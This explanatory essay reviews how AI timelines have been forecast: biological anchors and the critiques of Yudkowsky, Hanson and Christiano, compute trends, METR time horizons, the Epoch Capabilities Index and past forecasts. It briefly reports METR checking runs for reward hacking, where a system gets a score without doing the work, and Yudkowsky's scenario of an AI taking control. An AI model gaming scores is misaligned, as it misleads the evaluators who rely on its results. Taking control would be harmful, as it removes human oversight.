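The longest ships had reached 100 metres in about 1843 and 200 metres with the Great Eastern in 1858, a doubling in fifteen years. The scientist suspects that the Great Eastern is exceptional (AI Impacts put its tonnage four centuries ahead of the naval trend) and chooses eighteen years instead. The scientist's estimate of the moon's diameter, which is too small by a factor of ten, is 350,000 metres:

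350,000 / 200 = 1,750

log₂(1,750) ≈ 10.8 doublings

10.8 × 18 years ≈ 194 years

1858 + 194 = 2052

Alexander chose the numbers to match Cotra's median, and says this was easy. With the moon's real diameter of about 3,470 kilometres, the date would be about 2111. With the smaller moon and the original doubling time of fifteen years, it would be about 2020.

The extrapolation was wrong, since the longest ship ever built was only a little over twice as long as the Great Eastern. But the forecast would have failed even if the extrapolation had been perfect. Had shipyards kept to the curve, the longest ship of 1957 would have measured about nine kilometres, but Sputnik, which went into orbit that year, was a metal ball 58 centimetres wide. The forecast used the wrong threshold, because the moon's size is not what keeps it in space.

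Alexander then defends Cotra by arguing that enough computing can, in principle, make up for a lack of understanding. A program could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, and researchers who had no idea how to design a mind could rerun evolution until one appeared. Both would take absurd amounts of computing. Understanding reduces the amount needed, which Cotra had already allowed for as progress in algorithms. Alexander's Victorian replies that a long enough ship, stood on its end, would also let people climb into space, and that engineers are only looking for a more efficient way.

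The Victorian's answer is useful as an upper limit on the date of space travel. Space begins about 100 kilometres up, and the curve for ship length reaches 100 kilometres in about 2019. If a ship that long could stand upright, people could climb it to space. They reached space about sixty years earlier, by a method that did not need a large ship. Whether Cotra's thresholds are any better depends on how closely computing power is connected with intelligence. Building longer ships had not brought people any closer to space, whereas AI systems had been improving as their developers used more computing.

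### The twenty-watt argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejects thresholds from biology altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been warning about advanced AI for two decades. He wrote the essay as an argument with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects a computer to become intelligent once it can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how brains compute and nothing about how the first human-level AI will. The objection applies equally to the evolution anchor, because engineers testing ideas on computers do not search for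 designs the way natural selection does.

Yudkowsky says that the date when machines match people depends on three things: how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a curve only for available computing. He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum.

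He goes further and argues that anchors usually give dates that are too late. Researchers keep finding methods that need less computing and rarely lose them, so the amount needed should fall, perhaps through a discovery that cuts it far more than a steady halving every two or three years would. Astral Codex Ten points out, however, that new methods have not always needed less computing. Moravec wrote before researchers used vast amounts of computing for training, which is why Cotra's threshold was far higher than his. Yudkowsky replies that the computing needed for training should lie somewhere between that of evolution, which searched blindly, and that of childhood, in which a brain learns efficiently. He expects new methods to move it closer to childhood.

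Yudkowsky's use of Moravec's record is less convincing. In the dialogue, Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, replied in the comments that this was Moravec's date for a $10 million supercomputer with the necessary power, and that in *Mind Children* Moravec did not expect a $1,000 machine to match it until 2030. Christiano also objected that Yudkowsky could not dismiss anchors as a trick that never works without showing that some other method had worked better.

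Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. When Matthew Barnett plotted past forecasts, they fit Platt's law poorly until he removed every prediction later than 2100. The median of the remaining forecasts was 25 years ahead. This is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust uncertain numbers until the answer sounds sensible, but it is little evidence that Cotra did.

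In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the objection in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that extending a steady line for another year or two often works, but argues that nobody knows which level on the line matters. Its example is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. A forecaster may be able to predict a future model's perplexity, but developers can only learn how well a model with that score plays chess by building it.

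This version is harder to answer because it does not depend on any comparison with brains. It applies to any measure, however smoothly it rises, until someone links the measure's values to abilities.

### Which patterns carry over to AI?

Yudkowsky had debated a more general form of the problem with Robin Hanson in late 2008, in a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about whether a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He drew on his history of growth modes and on economists' knowledge that new ideas usually spread among many competing firms.

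Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that any forecast has to leave out most of the detail, but they disagreed about which simplifying concepts to trust. Hanson thought a concept should be shown to work on familiar cases before anyone applies it to distant ones. Economists had tested their ideas about growth, trade and the spread of inventions against many cases. Yudkowsky's main idea, that an AI which could redesign itself would set off a runaway cycle of improvement, had not been tested in this way. Hanson thought the far future was the worst place to try out new concepts, because people can invent endless ones that sound right there and nothing can contradict them.

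Yudkowsky replied that many abstractions can fit the same past but lead to completely different predictions once the causes change. All the growth that economists had studied took place while the human brain stayed much the same. If machines took over the research, that condition would no longer hold.

Yudkowsky had asked Ray Kurzweil a similar question a few years earlier, when Kurzweil predicted human-level machines and then several more decades of Moore's law at its usual pace. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same if the researchers were programs that could think thousands of times faster. Kurzweil answered that Moore's law would need the faster research to stay on track.

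A simple example shows how much turns on this. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of research. While humans do the work, that means every two calendar years. If the researchers are programs running on the computers they design, the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total time for all further doublings approaches four years:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

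Doubling "every two calendar years" and doubling "every two years of research" fit the record of human research equally well, so a forecaster has to choose between them based on an understanding of what causes the growth. Yudkowsky is right about this, but the runaway series depends on the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of research, and the history of chips suggests that doublings become harder.

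Hanson's rule is still a good defence against wishful theories, but both sides apply it too loosely. Engineers have tested Moore's law on transistor counts for half a century, but nobody has tested a rule for how much computing a machine needs to match a brain. By Hanson's own standard, we have some reason to trust the curve in Moravec's and Cotra's forecasts, but not the threshold. Hanson's growth modes are hardly better supported than the threshold, since they rest on only two or three transitions.

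### Is computing what drives progress?

The most popular comment on Yudkowsky's essay came from Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with both camps. Shulman argued that AI progress depends on computing power, researchers' work and time, and that computing power had changed by far the most, growing by many powers of ten while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. Much of the progress in software also depends on hardware, because researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and use methods that would have been hopeless on slower machines.

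Since computing and research effort grew together, we cannot tell from their history alone which mattered more. Shulman pointed to experiments that run old software on new machines and new software on old ones. Christiano described one for chess. A 2016 program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware had contributed several times as much as software.

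But the answer depends on the level of play. Christiano added that software looks much more important if the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because the old programs could not reach that level with any amount of computing. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to Cotra's steady rate of algorithmic progress. That rate implies that the methods of 2006, given about fifty times as much computing, could have matched the AI systems of 2021, which he thinks is plainly false.

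Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested how both observations could be true. Each method improves with more computing power up to a point, then gains little. New methods raise that point, so they let progress continue without necessarily being much more efficient at the old scale. If researchers usually find the next method soon after they have the computing power to use it, computing power will be a good guide to progress even though it could not have produced that progress alone.

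This is the strongest answer to the ship parable, because it explains why AI should improve as computing grows, while no similar reason linked ships to space. But it doesn't establish how much computing human-level AI needs. Charlie Steiner objected that even if software had always adapted to the available hardware, it could still change that amount by more than twenty powers of ten.

### Anchors as limits

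Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, thought Yudkowsky had attacked a claim that Cotra did not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful, because a limit on the date can be informative even when it doesn't come close to giving a precise one.

Cotra's model estimates when one expensive route to transformative AI will become affordable. Developers could then take that route or any cheaper one, including one nobody has thought of yet. A cheaper new method would bring transformative AI sooner, but the estimate would still hold as a latest date. In passages Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra says that by this argument her probabilities would be too low. She treated them as a central estimate anyway, because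 other things could cause delay. She expected the model's probabilities to be too high for years as close as 2025, when developers might have enough computing but lack the right data or testing, and too low for years as distant as 2075.

Karnofsky also answers the twenty-watt argument. He would take a forecast based on electrical power seriously if AI systems improved steadily as they used more of it, if they had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect's brain uses, if they were only now approaching the power of a human brain and starting to see and recognise speech, and if no better measure was available. He thinks all of this is roughly true of computation. On this view, comparisons between existing machines and animals give us reason to trust an anchor, because they provide reference points on the curve below the human level. These comparisons are crude, though. Alexander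 did not know what to make of Cotra's comparison between a honeybee and a program that plays the video game StarCraft.

The limit also assumes that the expensive route would eventually produce a machine that matches people. Yudkowsky suspected it would not, because he expected a model with GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size of a brain, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design would probably be enough, given decades of further work on methods and training environments. Their underlying disagreement is about how neural networks learn, and neither the curve for computing power nor the figure for the brain can resolve it.

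Karnofsky thought the anchors were mainly useful for changing the minds of people who assumed that human-level AI was nowhere close. He did not think people who had other reasons to expect it sooner should change their views because of the anchors. His own median was about 2060, and he knew several people who had used the same report to arrive at estimates of fifteen years or less.

### Weaker versions first

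Christiano's broader position makes the exact threshold less important. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one. Many people are competing to make useful AI, so they will build and sell the weaker version as soon as it is worth having. Machines that could do much of human work would therefore come before a machine that could do all of it, and they would already have changed the economy.

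The best-known counterexample is the human brain. It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar structure, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so they may have missed large, easy improvements. He argues that AI developers, who aim directly at useful abilities, should find such improvements sooner.

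Korzekwa found that the first versions of technologies are usually of little practical use, which moderately supports Christiano's argument, although nuclear weapons were an enormous exception. The argument is also weaker where one missing component makes everything else useless, as a lack of range did for the first aeroplanes that tried to cross the Atlantic.

If he is right, forecasters do not need to know the final threshold in advance. They can observe what systems can do at each point on the curve and judge the next step from that. This would answer part of Yudkowsky and Soares's objection, but it would work best for short extrapolations, which they already accept are often reliable.

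### What each view predicts

Christiano proposed testing whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he expected that it would. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this sequence, and thinks AI could become powerful enough to take control while its effect on economic statistics is still small. Hanson's view implies that many organisations would share the gains and no single system would get far ahead, even if growth became extremely fast.

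A long halt in the growth of computing would help to test Shulman's view against Yudkowsky's. Shulman would expect AI progress to slow sharply, because researchers could no longer build larger models or run many of the experiments that lead to better methods. Yudkowsky would expect that a new idea could still cut the computing needed by a very large factor and bring human-level AI without faster machines.

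Cotra's forecast put 80 per cent of its weight on thresholds of 10^36 operations or fewer, assuming 2020 algorithms. If developers passed that level, after adjusting for better algorithms, without building a transformative system, most of her anchors would have been too low. Nearly all of them would have been too high if a system transformed the economy with far less than 10^30 operations.

Yudkowsky's view is the hardest to test because he declined to give a date. His clearest prediction was that if human-level AI took until about 2040, it would come from a method that Cotra's model did not describe. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged in February 2026 that no change in method that large had happened yet. But human-level AI well before 2040 would not count against him, because he had allowed that existing methods might be enough if it came that soon.

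## What do today's AI trend lines measure, and what do they miss?

Cotra had to base a threshold on the brain because nobody had a good direct measure of how much human work an AI system could do. METR now publishes one, its time-horizon estimates, and the research group Epoch AI publishes another, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Forecasters use both alongside older curves for the computing power that goes into AI. The computing curves measure a physical quantity but don't show what a system can do. The performance curves come closer to showing that, but they depend on the choice of test tasks.

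### Computing power

The computation used to train leading AI models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). That is growth of four to five times a year, compared with about 1.4 times under Moore's law. Most of the difference came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

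Since 2024, the supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months over that period. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run kept growing 4.5-fold a year while chip sales grew 2.5-fold, its share of the new chips would have to grow 1.8-fold each year. Developers also need chips to run their models for customers, so the two trends cannot both continue for long.

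Electricity is another limit. Epoch's estimate for the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, was 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Outsiders can check a figure like this more easily than the size of a training run, because a company cannot hide a building and its power lines. But measures of energy use don't capture gains in efficiency.

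All three series leave out algorithmic efficiency, meaning how good a result developers can get from a given amount of computation. It improves when researchers find better training methods, network designs or data. Forecasters often combine it with the amount of computation:

effective compute = operations × efficiency of the methods

Suppose training compute doubles every six months and better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every year. Effective compute then grows eightfold a year, but a chart of operations would show only fourfold growth.

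Researchers have to infer efficiency from results, and their estimates depend on which result they choose. O'Neill and colleagues report that the smallest model able to solve a certain difficult problem has been halving in size every three months. But size is an imperfect measure of efficiency, because a developer can make a small model match a larger one by training it on much more data. Most of the compute saved is then in running the model rather than training it.

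Computing power still deserves some trust as a guide to progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that its trends carry real predictive information. The trends follow from the economics of hardware, investors have their own money at stake, and larger training runs have improved models fairly regularly. This supports a forecast of how much computing power developers will have in a year or two, but not of what a model trained with it will be able to do. Cotra's forecast was also missing this step from computing power to capability.

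### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 of them, up from 170 in the first version. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and the longest take more than a day of work. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed, in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

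Next, an AI system with suitable tools attempts each task six times. Staff check the runs for reward hacking, in which a system gets the score without doing the work, and correct the results. They then fit a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. The constant α is higher for a more capable system, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50 per cent, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

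The table shows the curve for an imaginary system with a time horizon of two hours and β set to 0.6.

| Time a person needs | System's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

Finally, METR plots each system's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic axis and draws a straight line through the leading systems. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons. The exponential growth is therefore an empirical result, not a product of the method, unlike much of the regularity in the small-arms score.

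A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. According to METR, AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon mainly reflects what share of tasks a system can do, and much less how reliable it is on any one of them. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems. In their analysis, 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if each run were an independent coin toss.

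### The newest values

The first four rows of the table come from METR's January 2026 estimates. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a news report by The Information, as cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| System | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
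|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | not reported |

How fast the horizon has been growing depends on where the line starts and on which tasks METR used:

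| Systems released | Doubling time, first 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth of 3.6 times a year, and one of 89 days means 17 times. The trends over shorter periods suggest that progress has sped up, but they are based on few systems. Only 11 of the systems METR tested on the revised tasks were the best available when they came out.

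METR updated the chart again on 20 November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The last two rows of the first table give a similar rate. The rise from 12 hours to a 40-hour week in seven months is 1.7 doublings, or one about every four months, though METR changed its tasks in between.

### Too few long tasks

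The curve is least certain for the longest tasks, where forecasters most want to use it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those; the times for the other 26 are estimates. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in March that she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. Its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace.

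With so few hard tasks left, small decisions about the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) found a mistake in its statistical model, and correcting it cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older ones. Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent.

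METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier tasks, so any estimate of a working-week horizon depends on the tasks it added in November. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI should stay the same beyond the present range. There could be other stretches like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

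The horizon also depends on whom METR timed. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a different set of machine-learning tasks and finds a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's, but horizons nearly four times as long. The growth rate therefore seems to depend much less on the tasks and the human baseline than the level does. One possible reason for the longer horizons is that WeirdML's baseline is a typical AI researcher working without AI help, while some of the people METR timed could use AI. Because AI help makes people faster, the same task counts as shorter. The WeirdML times are also estimates by AI models, with no human timings to check them against.

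### Tidy tasks

Automatic scoring requires tasks with clear instructions and a definite right answer, and most jobs include few such tasks. METR's tasks also require no background knowledge of a particular project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, who would be slower than someone who already knows the code.

Scoring methods can overstate what AI systems can do. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether AI systems can fix problems in real software. Their reasons included poor code quality and departures from the project's conventions. METR also found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked whether it worked.

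In its November update, METR tested AI systems on tasks that call for judgement, because AI research needs this kind of judgement as well as coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, the systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. In the other, the systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

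A good explanation for the gap is that much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for success over many attempts. This method works best where a program can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is hard to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show. Tasks that are easy to score automatically are therefore also easy to train on, so a chart of them will tend to show the abilities that are improving fastest. The chart could keep rising at the same rate while other abilities lag further behind.

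The horizon is the length of the software tasks that a system completes at a fixed success rate, and for the same reason it is a mistake to treat it as an amount of capability. O'Neill and colleagues write that a seven-month doubling time means AI systems become "over three times more capable each year", but it is the task length that triples. If the chart had used lines of code per task, the same progress would have given a different multiple, and neither multiple would be the growth rate of capability.

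### How the success rate changes the answer

Half the time is a low standard for most work. The imaginary system with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent has much shorter ones at higher success rates:

| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds |

METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons and finds that they grow at similar rates. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. For example, if 1% of the tasks were impossible, no system could score above 99%.

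This weakness affects the most striking evidence against the time-horizon chart. OpenAI and Google have released data on how well AI does the work that their own staff give it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with the horizons expected from the same models' scores on Epoch's index. At 80 per cent success, the expected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam's estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes.

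Naam concludes that real work is far messier than the tests, and METR's own results support that. But a gap measured at an 80 per cent success rate can exaggerate the problem. Some real requests might fail whatever their length, because the instructions are unclear, a file is missing or nobody could have done what the person asked. The table shows how such failures would affect the same imaginary system.

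| Requests that fail regardless of length | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 15% | 79 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 19% | 69 minutes | 46 seconds |
| 20% or more | 67 minutes or less | none |

When 19% of requests fail in this way, the 80% horizon falls by a factor of 32, almost the whole gap that Naam found for OpenAI, while the 50% horizon falls by less than half. These failures matter to anyone who has to rely on the system, whatever the cause, but they are much weaker evidence that it cannot do long tasks. Comparing 50% horizons would be a better test of that ability. Naam's expected horizons are also converted from another measure, not measured directly on METR's tasks, which adds another source of error.

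### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Unlike a time horizon, it does not require tasks that somebody has timed. But the scores are hard to compare, because no two models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, and 80 per cent on an easy benchmark may indicate less ability than 20 per cent on a hard one.

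Epoch solves this with item-response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. The theory gives each model one number for its ability and each benchmark one for its difficulty, and chooses the numbers that best reproduce the known scores. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a sets how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The table shows three imaginary models and two benchmarks, with a set to 1.

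| Model | Ability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| B | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| C | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

The easy benchmark barely separates B from C, but the hard one separates them clearly. Because A and B have scores on both, the statistician can work out how much harder the hard one is, and can then place a later model on the same scale without testing it on the easy one. This lets the index continue when old benchmarks become too easy, much as Kurzweil's chart continued when one kind of computer replaced another.

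The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that the units have no meaning outside the index. Readers can't picture a point on the index the way they can picture an hour of human work. Nothing guarantees that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, so a straight line on a chart of the index is not evidence that AI is improving linearly or exponentially.

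The index and the time horizon may be more similar in practice than they look. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate one ability number for each system, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these numbers were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than their own improved horizon estimates were. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may be measuring a general ability at software tasks, with hours as a convenient label.

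### Full marks

Benchmarks are quickly becoming too easy. Sarma and colleagues write that leading ones often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Two of the hardest did so in September 2026. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, leading models scored under 1 per cent when it came out in March 2026. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

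Nobody could have predicted from these scores alone how much better the next model would be. Scores on a benchmark with a maximum of 100 per cent always follow an S-curve, and the test sets the ceiling rather than the models' abilities, just as the Panama Canal's locks limit the width of the ships that use it. Some scores may also be too high because test questions have leaked into training data, which Sarma and colleagues say has happened with many widely used benchmarks.

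The ARC-AGI-3 result also depended on how OpenAI ran the test. The company used an adapter, software that let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, considers this reasonable because OpenAI's products may work the same way, but objects that OpenAI's chart compared the result with those of older models that had no adapter. Two months later, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, verified a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, which is higher than Astra's score on that setup but lower than its score on the adapted one.

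Both scores are valid, but they serve different purposes. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, while the adapted one shows more of what a customer could get from a model with suitable software around it. A trend line should use the same setup throughout. When METR changed the software that runs its tests, it checked the effect on its results by measuring five systems on the original tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. The changes were well within the margins of error and much smaller than the growth from one generation of models to the next.

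### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public charts show only the models someone has been able to test, and laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. Some released models are missing too. METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3 when it last updated its list of results from the 228 tasks, and it warns readers not to treat that list as complete.

If laboratories' best private models stay ahead of the best public ones by a constant length of time, the public trend line understates the level of capability but not its rate of growth. For example, with a lead of four months and a doubling time of four months, the best private model would have twice the horizon of the best public one. If the lead is getting longer, the public line also understates the rate of growth.

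There is some evidence of this at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate put the company's recent progress at about 1.7 times its former pace, and that adding newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. He writes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump in spring 2026 rather than a lasting change of pace.

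METR reached a similar figure after Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers cannot check most of the reasons for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, and adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also compares index points gained per year, so it depends on those points being comparable.

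### Do scores predict real work?

An incomplete measure can still be useful if it ranks AI models correctly and predicts results that its makers did not use to build it. The time horizon does fairly well on both counts within its own field. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to some families of tasks, tested them on others, and found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether an AI system would succeed. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differed greatly. It expects them to vary by several powers of ten across all economically valuable work.

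The link between how long a task takes people and whether AI succeeds at it is weaker outside software. METR found little relationship on tasks that involve understanding video, and Nguyen and Fithian cite another team that found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks. In those fields a time horizon has little meaning, because a system that fails on a ten-minute task may succeed on a two-hour one. An index built on scores alone could still work there, because it doesn't assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI.

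Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch tested its own index against ordinary work by giving six models tasks that its staff do. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Those two scored about the same on the index, but when people graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Tests with a single correct answer would rarely expose these weaknesses.

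One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and Epoch's work is mostly research and writing, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. Benchmarks agree closely when models differ greatly in ability. No sensible test would rank GPT-4, with a horizon of under four minutes, above a model that can do a week's work. Correlations between benchmarks therefore look high in any collection that covers several years, since newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. Among the best models of a single month, the differences are small, and the order can change with the task, the grader or the test software. This matters to a company choosing between two of those models, but not for a trend line over years.

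This is a good defence of both measures as records of progress, but it doesn't give forecasters a threshold. Sarma and colleagues recommend using several imperfect measures together and deciding in advance which events should make planners think again. Their examples include AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI systems that do more than half of AI research. The time horizon, already about a week, bears directly on the first example, at least for tidy projects. It gives no date for the second, because researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and no one has yet plotted a trend in how well AI does that.

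## How have trend-based forecasts of AI turned out?

Forecasters have put dates on human-level machines since the 1960s, and some of those dates have passed. Since 2025 they have also published forecasts of AI's time horizon that anyone can check within months. When a forecast's date is still ahead, we can only check whether progress so far has been faster or slower than the forecast implied.

### Dates for human-level machines

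*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists several early forecasts, including those of the statistician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge. For a newer forecast, researchers at Epoch AI estimated how much computing it would take to train a model whose scientific writing an expert could not tell from a person's. Their method did not rely on the brain. The table also includes forecasts by Moravec and Cotra.

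| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Machines surpass people, probably in the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Moravec | Late 1970s | Hardware for a human-level machine by about 2000 | Hardware arrived, machine did not |
| Vinge | 1993 | Machines surpass people between 2005 and 2030 | Open until 2030 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity in 2021 | Wrong |
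| Moravec | 1990s | Robots start to rival human intelligence by 2050 | Not due |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI around 2029, Singularity in 2045 | Not due |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI, median 2052 | Not due |
| Epoch AI | 2023 | Transformative AI, median 2029 | Not due |

Moravec's early forecast assumed that AI would receive as much effort as weapons laboratories did. He estimated that human-level AI would need 10^12 operations per second. ASCI Red became the first computer to reach that speed in 1996, but it belonged to an American nuclear weapons laboratory. By 2012 AI researchers were training networks on graphics cards that were just as fast, but nobody had built a human-level machine. Moravec had predicted the growth of hardware well but set the threshold for human-level AI too low, at least for the methods of the time.

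Every forecast in the table whose date has passed was too early. This is weak evidence about the others, because a forecast can be shown to be too late only once the machine it predicts has arrived.

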